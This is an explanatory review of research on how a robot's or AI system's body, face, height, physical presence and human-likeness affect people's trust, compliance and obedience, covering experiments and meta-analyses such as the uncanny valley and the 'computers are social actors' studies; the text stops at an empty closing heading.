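# How the Body, Face, Voice and Perceived Gender of AI Systems Influence People

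## What it means for a machine's appearance to influence people

Someone usually chooses how a robot, on-screen character or voice assistant looks or sounds, including the height of its body, the shape of its face, the pitch of its voice and whether it seems male or female. Since the 1990s, psychologists and engineers have run experiments to test whether these choices affect how much people trust a machine, how often they follow its advice and how readily they carry out its requests.

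In a small study, *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of two robots giving the same spoken instructions and asked whether they would do what the robot told them. One robot was the TIAGo, a semi-humanoid machine with a head and broad shoulders, and the other was the Turtlebot, a small box on wheels. When a fire alarm was sounding and the robot said, "This is not a drill. Please follow me to the assembly point," 93% of those who saw the TIAGo said they would follow it, against 79% for the Turtlebot. The order reversed when the robot asked for a driver's licence or other identification, which 25% would hand to the TIAGo and 38% to the Turtlebot. More people would also obey the Turtlebot when asked to unplug a cable from another robot that had supposedly broken down (88%, against 66% for the TIAGo).

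People's explanations fit this pattern. They liked a robot that looked professional in an emergency, and the TIAGo's shoulders reminded them of a policeman or a guide. They described the Turtlebot's shape as cute and harmless. Which robot was more persuasive therefore depended on the request. These results call for some caution because people watched a video and said what they would do, and the significance test covers all three scenes together, so the difference within each scene is uncertain.

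### Appearance, behaviour and what people read into them

An AI system's embodiment is the form in which people encounter it, whether a physical robot, an on-screen avatar or a voice. Its presentation is the set of features people perceive in that form, such as size, face, voice, clothing and apparent gender, excluding the words it says. The TIAGo and the Turtlebot, for example, are both physical robots but have different presentations. If the same assistant spoke from a humanoid robot in one room and a loudspeaker in the next, its embodiment would differ between the rooms.

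Appearance, as distinct from behaviour, covers the features that stay fixed during an encounter, such as height or the presence of a face. Behaviour covers what the machine does, such as where it looks, how it gestures and how it words a request. Any of these can act as a social cue, a feature that people read as information about another being. Appearance and behaviour are hard to separate in an experiment because a machine's body limits what it can do. A robot without an arm, for example, cannot point to the exit. Weerawardhana and colleagues programmed each robot to gesture as far as its form allowed, so some of the TIAGo's advantage in the fire scene may have come from its movements. A strict swap test would keep the words and the task the same and change only the presentation.

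*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) argues that much of the research also confuses human-likeness with anthropomorphism. Human-likeness is how closely a machine's design resembles a person. Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to the machine. In the paper's example, a robot with humanlike eyes backs away when somebody approaches, and one onlooker concludes that it is frightened while another concludes that it is being polite, although the design is the same. People also attribute intentions to machines with no human features, and sometimes attribute nothing to a robot with a carefully designed face. A researcher who wants to know why a humanoid robot influenced people therefore has to measure both its human-likeness and the traits people attributed to it.

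### Trust, reliance, conformity, compliance and obedience

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches. In one, researchers borrow the scales psychologists use for trust between people and ask about competence, benevolence and integrity. In the other, they treat the machine as a tool and ask about functionality, helpfulness and reliability. A person might well call a talking loudspeaker reliable but find a question about its integrity odd.

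Reliance is acting on a system's advice. It is appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice, so a useful experiment includes both. Otherwise, someone who accepts all advice would appear to rely on it appropriately. Conformity is shifting one's judgement towards that of others, whether or not anyone asks for it. Measures of the two can look alike. In *The black sheep effect*, people playing a shell game with robots gave an answer, and the researchers counted how often they switched to a robot's answer when it disagreed with theirs. The paper calls this rate "trust", though it could equally measure reliance or conformity. *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* measures the percentage of a robot's suggestions that people followed and calls it compliance. Because these labels are so loose, it is safer to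 look at what participants did.

Compliance, in the narrower sense used here, is doing what one was asked to do when one was free to refuse. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, measured it with tedious work. They told students that an experiment was over and left them waiting for their course credit. A wheeled service table then drove in with a tablet, which invited them to fill in a questionnaire of 300 questions. After every 25 questions they could stop, so the total number gives a graded measure and not just a yes or no. (The study compared a short table with a tall one, and students answered more questions for the short one.)

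A researcher watched through a camera and steered the table to the armchair with a PlayStation controller. In this method, called Wizard of Oz control, a hidden person operates a machine that seems to act by itself. It gives every participant nearly the same encounter and lets researchers study machines that nobody has built yet. But part of the robot's competence comes from the operator, so researchers cannot judge from the results how well an autonomous version would perform.

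Obedience is following an order from someone who appears to have authority, often against one's own wishes. Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, treat it as a special case of compliance in which the authority demands something the person thinks is wrong. They wanted a milder test than Stanley Milgram's, in which an experimenter ordered people to give a stranger electric shocks. Their experimenter told participants to drop seven live beetles, one by one, into an electric coffee grinder and press the button. A hidden double bottom kept the beetles safe. Of the 23 people who received the plain instruction, 22 carried it out (96%). The experimenter reminded another 22 people that the decision was theirs, and only 7 of them did it (32%). The second group was needed to estimate how many people would have ground up the beetles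 anyway. The authority in this experiment was human, but the same experiment with a robot giving the instructions would measure obedience to a machine.

### Two measures of effect size

An effect size describes how large a difference is, which a significance test alone does not. This research mostly uses two.

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one thing doesn't help predict the other. In the beetle experiment, the correlation between getting the plain instruction and obeying was 0.67, which is very large for psychology. By comparison, r would be 0.2 if 60% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size obeyed.

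The other measure, d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose people rate a robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 9 with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new face raises the average from 5 to 6. Then d is 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect. The two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal. If they follow a bell curve, about three in ten people who saw the new face would rate the robot below the old face's average. Some papers report g instead, which is d corrected for small samples.

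### Complying with a machine one does not trust

Compliance is not a reliable measure of trust, though many experiments treat it as one. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that shows the problem, held in a furnished house at the University of Hertfordshire. Forty people came, one at a time, to have lunch with a friend who wasn't home yet, and were met by the friend's robot. The robot worked properly for some of them, but for others it got their selections wrong and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. In both cases, it then asked them to throw away a pile of unopened letters and pour orange juice into a plant. It also invited them to pick up the friend's laptop and gave them the password to log in.

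People who met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they complied with its requests about as often as the other participants did. When asked why they complied, 65% of all participants gave answers that the researchers classed as "autopilot", meaning that they had followed instructions without questioning them. Another 20% mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment. Such answers raise a problem for this whole line of research, because people may comply with a laboratory robot out of trust in the laboratory. The researchers' main report on the experiment, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), found, however, that willingness to comply with a request depended on whether the act could be undone.

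Weerawardhana and colleagues suggest another way that trusting a robot can differ from following it. Several people who said they would follow the robot out of a burning building explained that they would not know where else to go. On this view, trust requires a person to feel both at risk and able to choose, and a fire takes away the choice. The researchers think only one of their three scenes, the request for identification, involves enough risk and choice to test trust. If they are right, a questionnaire and a count of actions measure different things, and a study that reports only one of them leaves the other unknown.

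### The "computers are social actors" hypothesis

A machine's look or manner can affect people even when they know it is a machine. The most influential explanation is Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which is that people automatically apply the rules of human social life to computers. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass drew on 35 studies and claimed that everyone responds this way, including technology experts. They argued that for nearly all of human evolution, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed a way to tell the difference. People can override the response by thinking about it, but this takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or busy.

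Reeves and Nass denied that these social responses were anthropomorphism, by which they meant a mistaken belief that an object is human. Their participants held no such belief and did not think they were responding socially. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, use the word "mindlessly" for the same idea. If people are unaware of the response, researchers cannot detect it by asking them and have to watch what they do.

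The classic demonstration, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to be kinder about a teacher's work when the teacher is the one asking. Students took a lesson and a test on a computer that had no face or voice and never called itself "I". The computer then praised its own teaching. Some students rated its performance on that same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer rated it more favorably, with an average of 5.6 compared with 4.5.

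Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment using the original scripts and 132 people, compared with about ten per group in the 1994 comparison. Both averages were 5.7 (d = −0.03). The 1994 difference works out to roughly 1.6 standard deviations, so an effect near that size would have been very hard to miss.

Heyselaar attributes the effect to the technology being unfamiliar. The students of the early 1990s used computers daily, but for email and word processing, and a computer that commented on its own work was new to them. Other research also suggests that novelty matters. Children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. Heyselaar's explanation is a serious problem for a theory based on evolution, since thirty years should not change an inherited reflex.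 But one failed replication cannot show that novelty caused the original result, which may have been a fluke of a tiny sample. Heyselaar also points out that people today may assume all computers are connected, in which case participants could have been polite to both computers.

Researchers disagree about what this means for newer machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the replication but still expects the hypothesis to hold for chatbots and language models, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?* found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat other people, and suggests that robots may no longer be a novelty either. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* sets out a revised version of the hypothesis, in which experienced users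 gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines and stop relying on the habits they use with people.

There was evidence against the strong claim that people treat machines just like people before the question of novelty arose. Schechtman had people hold a typed conversation with scripted replies, and told some that they were talking to a program and others that a person was answering from the next room. Those who thought they were talking to a person did much more of what people normally do to establish a relationship. So what people believe they are talking to affects how they behave, even when the replies come from the same script.

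### The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism

The main alternative is that the response depends on certain conditions. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three things determine how much a person attributes human traits to something.

One factor is that people know more about being human than about being anything else, and they use that knowledge to interpret whatever seems to fit it. Resemblance to a human makes this easier, and Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives eyes or a voice as features that can be enough to trigger it. This part of the theory bears most directly on design.

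Another is the need to predict and control one's surroundings, which Waytz calls effectance motivation in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. Treating a puzzling object as if it had intentions gives a person some way to anticipate what it will do. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell (2019) cites a study in which people watched a short film of two dogs and attributed more human qualities to the less predictable one.

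The last is the need for company. People who lack social contact look for it elsewhere, and may find it in a machine.

On this account, responses should vary with the person, the machine and the situation, whereas Reeves and Nass expected everybody to respond in much the same way. This makes Heyselaar's result less surprising, because an ordinary desktop computer has no face or voice, and by 2022 few people found its behavior hard to predict. However, this explanation was made after the result was known, and the replication did not measure any of the three factors. Phillips and de Visser likewise expect people to anthropomorphize robots less as they come to understand them, though unevenly, because some people are more inclined to anthropomorphize than others. Experiments in which people meet an unfamiliar robot once, briefly, may therefore overstate how much the same robot would influence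 people who live with it.

Crowell tested the knowledge factor directly by showing 99 students a video of a robot chatting with a student. Some saw the Nao, a humanoid under two feet tall, and others saw the PeopleBot, which is about five feet tall and has grippers and a shelf of cameras. The script and the voice were the same. The theory predicts that people will attribute more human traits to the humanoid, but on one of the main measures the students attributed more to the PeopleBot. Crowell suspects that the Nao's size made it look like a toy. Students also ascribed more human social qualities to a robot when they had heard that a person was controlling it remotely than when they believed it was acting on its own, though they may have been describing the operator.

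## Human-likeness and the face

People often call the Nao a humanoid, yet the students in Crowell's study attributed more human traits to a wheeled robot with grippers. Roboticists use "humanoid" loosely, even for machines that share only a couple of features with people, such as friendly hand gestures or moving lips. Human-likeness is a matter of degree, so researchers need a way to measure it if they want to compare studies that used different robots.

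### Scoring a robot from 0 to 100

In 2018, Xuan Zhao, Elizabeth Phillips, Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle of Brown University presented the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, or ABOT, which scores robots from 0 (not at all like a person) to 100 (indistinguishable from one). According to Communications of the ACM, they collected photographs of 200 robots and asked 98 people to rate how human-like each one looked. They then asked more than 1,000 people which of 18 physical features each robot had, including eyebrows, hair, fingers, legs, wheels and caterpillar tracks. By matching the ratings to the features, they produced an algorithm that can score a new design from the answers to 18 questions, without another survey.

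The Nao scores 45.9 for human-likeness. Pepper, a larger robot on wheels that helps customers in shops, scores 42.2. Jibo, a tabletop assistant, is near the bottom with 1.4. Geminoid has the highest score, 92.6. It is an android, a robot designed to look as much like a real person as possible, and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro built it as a double of himself. Small details can change the score a lot. A robot with a head, face, nose and eyes scores 23.7, and adding eyebrows raises that to 30.1.

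SoftBank, which makes both the Nao and Pepper, objected that features such as hair and eyebrows belong to androids, and that a robot's gestures and speech do more to make it seem human. Tony Belpaeme, a roboticist at the University of Plymouth, was concerned that the raters saw still photographs of robots cut out against a white background, so they could not see how a robot moved or how big it was. Size is relevant to Crowell's result, since Crowell suspected that the Nao looked like a toy because it was small.

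A single score also doesn't show which features make a robot look human. In a seminar described in Robohub's *What People See in a Robot* (2018), Malle argued that appearance varies separately in the body and limbs, the face, and surface features such as skin and eyelashes. Two robots could therefore have similar scores even if one has arms and legs and the other has a detailed face. A successor database, Zhejiang University's *ABOT 2.0*, instead covers how a robot's appearance shapes people's beliefs about its social abilities. Such beliefs are closer to anthropomorphism than to human-likeness, so a researcher might want both scores.

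### How much appearance matters compared with other cues

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, Xu, Chen and You (2023) pooled 44 studies, with 4,147 participants in total, to find out which social cues most increase trust. Pooling studies in a meta-analysis like this makes a single odd result less important. In each study, they compared the most human-like version of a cue with the most machine-like one. A positive correlation means that people reported more trust in the human-like version.

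| Cue | Example of a comparison | Studies | Correlation with trust (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Human-like or machine-like robot | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | Human or synthetic voice | 8 | 0.13 |
| Face | With or without eye gaze | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Movement | Smooth or uneven movement | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Language | Human-like or machine-like wording | 7 | 0.22 |

Some studies reported only that a result was not significant, without giving a number. Xu and colleagues counted these results as zero for the lower figures in the table and left them out for the higher ones. The range for movement is wide because four of its eight results had no number.

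Appearance had the weakest effect, with an r of 0.12. That is equivalent to 56% of people trusting the human-like robot and 44% trusting the machine-like one, and the margin of error includes no effect. The studies behind the higher figure for faces varied facial expressions and gaze, so they don't show that the shape of a face matters more than the rest of the body. One of the seven comparisons behind the language figure was between a robot that made errors and one that made none. People have good reason to trust the second robot more however it speaks, so the figure may not measure the effect of language alone.

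Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak effect of appearance. Some robots may have looked human enough to be unsettling. People may see obviously mechanical robots as more objective, which would offset any benefit of a human-like body. Or humanoid robots may no longer be a novelty, as Heyselaar argued for desktop computers. Their analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. They did find that social cues had smaller effects on trust among university participants than among others, so experiments that recruit on campus may underestimate the effects on everyone else.

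All of these correlations concern opinions, because Xu and colleagues removed five articles that measured behaviour, such as how people allocated resources. The table therefore doesn't show that a human-like robot would get more people to follow its advice, especially since the visitors in Salem and colleagues' study complied with a faulty robot that they did not trust. The literature search ended on 13 May 2020, so the pool includes no studies of the more fluent talking machines developed since then.

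### The uncanny valley

Averages like these could hide a more complicated pattern. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like a machine more as it becomes more human-like, until the resemblance is close but imperfect and the machine seems cold and eerie. He thought liking would return once the machine could pass for a person. On a graph, the drop in liking looks like a valley, so the idea is called the uncanny valley. Mori also expected a moving android to repel people more than the same android standing still. He based the curve on his own experience and conjecture, and researchers only began testing it seriously decades later.

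Researchers have not agreed on an explanation for the effect. Some think a mismatch, such as human skin with lifeless eyes, disturbs people. Others think the discomfort comes from difficulty deciding whether the thing is a person or a machine, or that it evolved to keep people away from disease. Several experiments suggest that people also become less tolerant of odd proportions as a face becomes more realistic. For example, huge eyes that look normal on a cartoon character look strange on a lifelike one.

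*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) pooled 247 effects from 72 studies. On average, responses to the figures at the bottom of the supposed valley differed from responses to those on either side by about one standard deviation (g = 1.01), a large effect. The pattern of significance levels suggested that the effect is real and not a product of selective publication.

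The size of the effect is less certain. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, and when Diel and colleagues removed the least precise quarter or so, g fell to 0.68. They also had to leave out 26 studies that didn't report enough numbers, mostly for non-significant results, so the true average may be lower still.

The size of the effect also depends on what near-human figures are compared with. The difference between near-human figures and real people (g = 1.34) was about twice as large as the difference between near-human figures and less human ones (g = 0.64). The larger difference partly reflects people's tendency to find other people warmer and more likeable than machines, whether or not the machines are eerie. The smaller difference is better evidence for an uncanny valley, because a simple preference for human-likeness would lead people to favor the near-human figures over the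 less human ones.

Many of the images were also unlike anything a robot designer would build. Studies that distorted a face, for example by changing its proportions, produced the largest average effect (g = 1.46). Just under half of the effects came from images or videos of existing robots, animated characters and people, but these usually differed in lighting, facial expression and camera angle as well as in human-likeness. Only three studies of this type standardized their images. Their average effect was still large (g = 0.82), but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

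A second meta-analysis, *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* by Mara and colleagues, covered only actual robots, which people met in person or saw in photographs or videos. It gathered 131 evaluations from 49 studies with 3,556 participants. All the studies used the Godspeed questionnaire, on which people usually rate a robot from 1 to 5 for qualities such as human-likeness and likeability. Liking rose with human-likeness, then levelled off about three quarters of the way up the scale without dropping.

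But hardly any of the robots scored above 3.5 for human-likeness, and a third of the evaluations were of the Nao. There was almost no data on the kind of machine that Mori had in mind, so Mara and colleagues conclude that they can neither confirm nor reject the valley. Movement made robots seem more human-like without making them more or less likeable, and it did not change the shape of the curve. (Only 19 of the evaluations were of robots that kept still.)

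Differences in human-likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in liking, so within the range tested, how human a robot seems is a weak predictor of how well people will like it. Even this weak relationship is hard to interpret because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who liked a robot may have rated it more human-like for that reason. The human-likeness scale also includes a question about whether the robot seems conscious, which mixes the robot's design with what people infer about its mind, a confusion Phillips and de Visser warn against.

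These findings don't establish whether eeriness changes how people behave. Diel and colleagues list a 2016 study by Mathur and Reichling among those that found a valley-shaped curve. That study also used an investment game, which measured trust by how much money people entrusted to a robot. In the meta-analysis, the effect on this behaviour was not significant. An android may make people uneasy without making them noticeably less willing to deal with it, though a single game is limited evidence.

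Designers can also avoid the problem by not aiming for a human face. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes a study in which Shaun Macdonald and Josh Yip of the University of Glasgow gave 24 volunteers augmented-reality headsets that overlaid faces on a Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a swinging tail. The faces were animal-like, robot-like, emoji-style, anime-style or just a pair of eyes. The researchers combined them with cat noises, human vocal sounds, electronic noises, music and the nonsense speech of a video game. Volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed emotion, how much empathy they aroused and how well they suited the robot.

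Animal-like faces ranked high on the robot's body, which had a tail, but anime-style faces ranked just as high. Yip attributes this to anime-style faces being more expressive than any real animal's face without feeling uncanny. The volunteers said it was very important to be able to read the robot's emotions, yet this had little influence on which designs they preferred. They also found human sounds easier to read than animal sounds but liked them less. So a face can be appealing without being human, and what people say they want from it doesn't reliably predict what they choose. The study measured only opinions about a companion robot that didn't ask anyone to do anything.

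### Faces that look trustworthy

People judge a stranger's trustworthiness from the face in less than a tenth of a second. These judgements can have serious consequences even when they are wrong. *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (Barrow and Moore, 2025) cites research in which courts found defendants with babyish faces guilty less often. Such faces are round, with large eyes, thin eyebrows and a small nose bridge.

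Barrow and Moore tested whether some of these features would work for a robot. They used a Furhat, which projects an animated face onto a translucent mask from behind, so researchers can change the eyes without building a new head. Thirty-two people at the University of Sheffield sat opposite the robot and saw eight faces, one for each combination of large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thin or thick eyebrows.

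After seeing each face, participants rated five statements about the robot, such as "I can trust the robot," and played a trust game. In this game, the player receives some tokens and decides how many to give to a partner. Those tokens are multiplied, and the partner decides how many to return. The player can end up with more tokens by trusting the partner, but risks losing whatever they hand over. Participants had a chance to win a £25 voucher, which gave them some reason to take the game seriously.

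Round eyes raised both trust ratings and the number of tokens people staked, so eye shape affected behaviour as well as opinion. Trust ratings on the seven-point scale averaged 4.3 for faces with round eyes and 3.7 for those with narrow eyes. Neither eye size nor eyebrow width made a significant difference overall. The most trusted face had small round eyes and thin eyebrows.

This only partly supports the idea that babyish faces inspire trust, since large eyes are the most obvious babyish feature. Participants described the large eyes as "very intense" or "alien in appearance", and Barrow and Moore think they made the eyes too big for the face. Eye shape also affected the ratings mostly when the eyes were small. The researchers note that the small narrow eyes were barely visible, so some people may have distrusted the robot for that reason. In the game, however, eye shape mattered about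 equally for large and small eyes. Barrow and Moore also wonder whether people would trust a robot more if its features resembled their own, but they did not test this.

An earlier experiment shows more fully how opinion and behaviour can differ. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018) had 72 adults make a drink for an alien with advice from SociBot, another robot with a projected face. Half of them saw a face with upturned eyebrows and lips, which earlier research had found to look most trustworthy on a human. The other half saw a face with downturned eyebrows and lips, which had been found to look least trustworthy. The researchers also varied whether the robot's apparent gender matched the participant's.

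Participants started with 20 credits and made ten choices of ingredient. A choice cost one credit if they made it themselves and two if they asked the robot, and each correct choice earned four. They did not learn which choices were correct until the game ended. The researchers measured trusting behaviour by how often participants paid for help. They also measured reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to limit their freedom to decide. The robot was deliberately pushy, with lines such as "Definitely, choose honey!", because an earlier study of theirs had found that forceful language from a robot led to more compliance and less reactance.

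People trusted the robot with the upturned features more, giving it an average rating of 5.29 out of 7, compared with 4.38 for the other robot. They also asked it for help more often, an average of 5.31 times out of ten compared with 4.25. They were about a point and a half less angry with it on a five-point scale, although both robots used the same forceful language. The face did not significantly change how many negative thoughts people reported. Matching the robot's gender to the participant's did not affect trust or requests for help.

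The face affected behaviour less than it affected trust ratings. Going by the reported averages and spreads, it shifted trust ratings by about 0.9 standard deviations and requests for help by about 0.5, and the second result was only just significant. The two measures were only weakly correlated (r = 0.15, not significant), so the people who said they trusted the robot were not reliably the ones who paid for its help. Ghazali and colleagues had planned to combine the measures into a single trust score but had to abandon this.

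Liking helps to explain the gap, because once the researchers accounted for how much people liked the robot, its face made no further difference to their trust ratings or their reactance. But liking did not predict how often people asked for help. The researchers suggest that competence mattered more for that decision, because people also rated the robot with the upturned features as more intelligent (3.84 out of 5, against 3.49). If so, a friendly face can make people think a robot is more competent than it is. Both robots gave the same kind of advice and spoke in the same manner, and players got no feedback that would help them judge either one.

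It is less clear which aspect of the face was responsible. Upturned lips and eyebrows look happy and downturned ones look angry, so the experiment may have compared a smile with a scowl. People also found the downturned face much less attractive. A designer could conclude that a robot should not look angry while giving orders, but the experiment doesn't show which bone structure or eye shape makes people trust a machine.

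### When the robot makes mistakes

In both experiments, participants had unusually little besides the face to judge the robot by. Barrow and Moore did not tell participants how many tokens the robot gave back, because the result of one round would have affected the next. Ghazali and colleagues did not reveal the correct answers until the end. People who use a robot at work or at home find out whether its advice is any good, which is better evidence than its face.

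Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied what happens at that point in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the experiment. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. For one group, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the other, it delivered the same script without moving or giving any of these signals.

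After some small talk, participants picked the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one they had not picked. They also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's opinion and could then change their ranking. The researchers counted how often people changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also gave participants questionnaires, measured brain activity with a sensor on the forehead, and tested saliva for oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding. The first two rounds went smoothly. In the third, Pepper made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with bad reasoning, interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves.

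The errors reduced Pepper's influence on people's decisions by more than half, and trust ratings fell sharply for both versions, including the expressive one that made eye contact and nodded. With the expressive Pepper, the errors also increased activity in brain regions that people use to reason about other minds, as if the participants had taken the mistakes for rudeness. Oxytocin rose as well, and the men with the highest levels trusted the expressive robot least and took its advice least often. The researchers think the hormone was a sign of wariness in this situation.

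It is less clear whether expressiveness made the damage worse. One of the researchers says in the university's release that errors do more harm to a charming robot's standing. But *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to them. The main evidence that expressiveness made the damage worse is an exploratory analysis, with about 25 men in each group, in which lower trust went with less influence only when the robot was expressive. Further tests that varied the order of the rounds only weakly supported the hormone result.

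The more secure finding is that reliability mattered more than charm. Trust should also match how reliable a system is. One of the researchers says in a George Mason University release that it "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized." By that standard, the men who met the faulty Pepper were right to be wary, and they would have been worse off if its face had kept them trusting it.

What people learn about a robot can change how its face looks to them. Science of Intelligence's *Friendly or hostile?* describes experiments in which people heard that a robot behaved helpfully or harmfully. They quickly began to attribute emotional expressions and mental states to it, although its face stayed the same. A face that looked friendly at first could therefore look sly after a few bad recommendations, but none of these studies tested that directly. Topoglu and colleagues gave both groups the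 same robot with the same face, and people never saw the robot fail in the experiments that varied the face. It therefore remains unknown whether a trustworthy-looking face reduces or increases the loss of trust after a mistake.

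## Physical presence, size and height

A robot's body, like its face, may affect people, because it takes up space, can block someone's way and may tower over a person who is sitting down. Discussions of these effects often conflate physical presence, absolute size and relative height. Physical presence is whether the robot is in the same room as the person. Absolute size is how tall, wide and heavy it is. Relative height is whether it stands above or below the person's eye level. A robot 130 cm tall is below the eye level of most standing adults but above that of most seated ones.

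### In the room or on a screen

In an experiment published in 2011, people worked with a humanoid robot on simple book-moving tasks. Some were in the same room as the robot, and others saw it on a live video feed. Both groups readily greeted it and cooperated with it. But people in the same room were more likely to carry out an unusual request from the robot, and they gave it more personal space.

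One mundane explanation is that gestures are harder to read on a flat screen, so the people watching the video may not have understood what the robot wanted. The researchers tested this by adding three-dimensional information to make the gestures clear, and the difference remained. (In Salem and colleagues' experiment, which also involved odd requests, everyone met the robot in person, so it can't show whether a robot on a screen would have had less success.)

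*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots tended to be more persuasive when physically present than on a screen, whether the screen showed the same robot or a virtual character. The survey looked at the direction of the results and did not calculate an average effect, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

Physical presence may also help people benefit from good advice. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* describes an experiment in which 100 people solved puzzles. Some received no advice, some received random advice, and the rest received personalized advice from a voice, a video of a robot or a robot in the room. The robot's physical presence improved learning.

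It is less clear that the robot has to be nearby. In *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, Kidd and Breazeal found that people responded differently to a robot and an animated character. Their second study suggested that this was because the robot was a real object, and that people would respond similarly to a robot that was somewhere else. Some of the advantage that other studies attribute to presence may therefore be a preference for real robots over animated characters. That preference can't explain the book-moving result, because both groups in that experiment dealt with a real robot.

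A recent meta-analysis seems to contradict the idea that physical presence matters. *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) drew on 34 studies that compared a robot in the room with the same type of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. It found no significant difference in anthropomorphism, engagement or social presence, the feeling of dealing with a real social being. It concluded that researchers can reasonably use virtual robots when they can't afford physical ones.

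These outcomes don't include compliance, however. People might find a robot on a screen just as engaging as one in the room but be less willing to do something strange for it. Similarly, within a single encounter in the 2011 experiment, the robot's presence affected compliance with the odd request but not greetings or ordinary cooperation.

The meta-analysis also does not rule out large differences in the outcomes it covered. Each average drew on only nine to eleven studies, many of them small. For engagement, the average correlation was 0.19 in size, about as large as some of the effects of social cues on trust that Xu and colleagues reported. It was not significant because the margin of error ran from just the other side of zero to 0.41. Results also varied between studies much more than chance would produce, so presence may matter in some situations and not in others.

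Esterwood and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis found an advantage for physical robots on objective measures, such as what people did, but not on questionnaires. Their own analysis included only five studies with objective measures of engagement, too few to settle the disagreement. In experiments like Weerawardhana and colleagues', people watched a video and said what they would do. Video may be adequate for finding out what people think of a robot, but there is less reason to rely on it to predict what they would do if the robot were in front of them.

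### A short table and a tall one

Faber and colleagues designed their service table to test the effect of height. The table asked students to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire. It was made of stackable magnetic modules, so the researchers could raise it from 95 cm to 132 cm by adding a module, without changing its colour, shape or materials. This comes close to a strict swap test, although the extra module also made the table bulkier.

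The researchers divided 44 students into two groups of 22, balanced for gender, agreeableness and attitudes towards robots. Before the table arrived, each student sat in an armchair and spent about ten minutes on a computer task that involved naming the ink colour of words.

The table then drove in and stopped 110 cm away. It didn't speak, and the only request was the text on its tablet. When the student picked up the tablet, the table backed away slightly. It left the room after the student put the tablet back.

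Height made little difference to whether students picked up the tablet. With the short table, 17 of 22 took it, and with the tall one, 15 of 22 did. But students answered more questions for the short table, averaging 132.9 compared with 80.6 for the tall one. They also felt more discomfort with the tall table (2.74 on a nine-point scale) than with the short one (1.87). Ratings of warmth and competence were almost the same for both tables.

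In interviews, 14 students described the short table positively, for example as "cute", and 8 described the tall one positively. Others found the tall table weird or scary. No student gave the table's height as a reason for helping or refusing. They said they wanted to help, were curious or had an exam to study for. This fits Nass and Moon's view that people can respond to a machine socially without realizing it, but the same answers would be likely if height had no effect.

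Faber and colleagues report p = 0.05 for both the number of questions and the discomfort. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if height had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The paper's test statistics correspond to slightly higher values, about 0.052 for the questions and 0.055 for discomfort. Neither result is therefore strictly significant, although p-values just above and just below 0.05 represent nearly the same strength of evidence.

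The size of the effect is even less certain. The gap of 52 questions is about 0.6 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from roughly no difference to about 105 questions. In a group of 22, one student who answers all 300 questions instead of none raises the average by almost 14, so four such students could account for the whole gap. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only large differences come near the threshold for significance. With 22 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

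The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that making a machine taller always makes people more compliant, but it is weaker evidence that making it shorter makes them more compliant. The researchers note that each student met the table only once, briefly, so the effect might wear off as people get used to the table.

### When a person speaks through the machine

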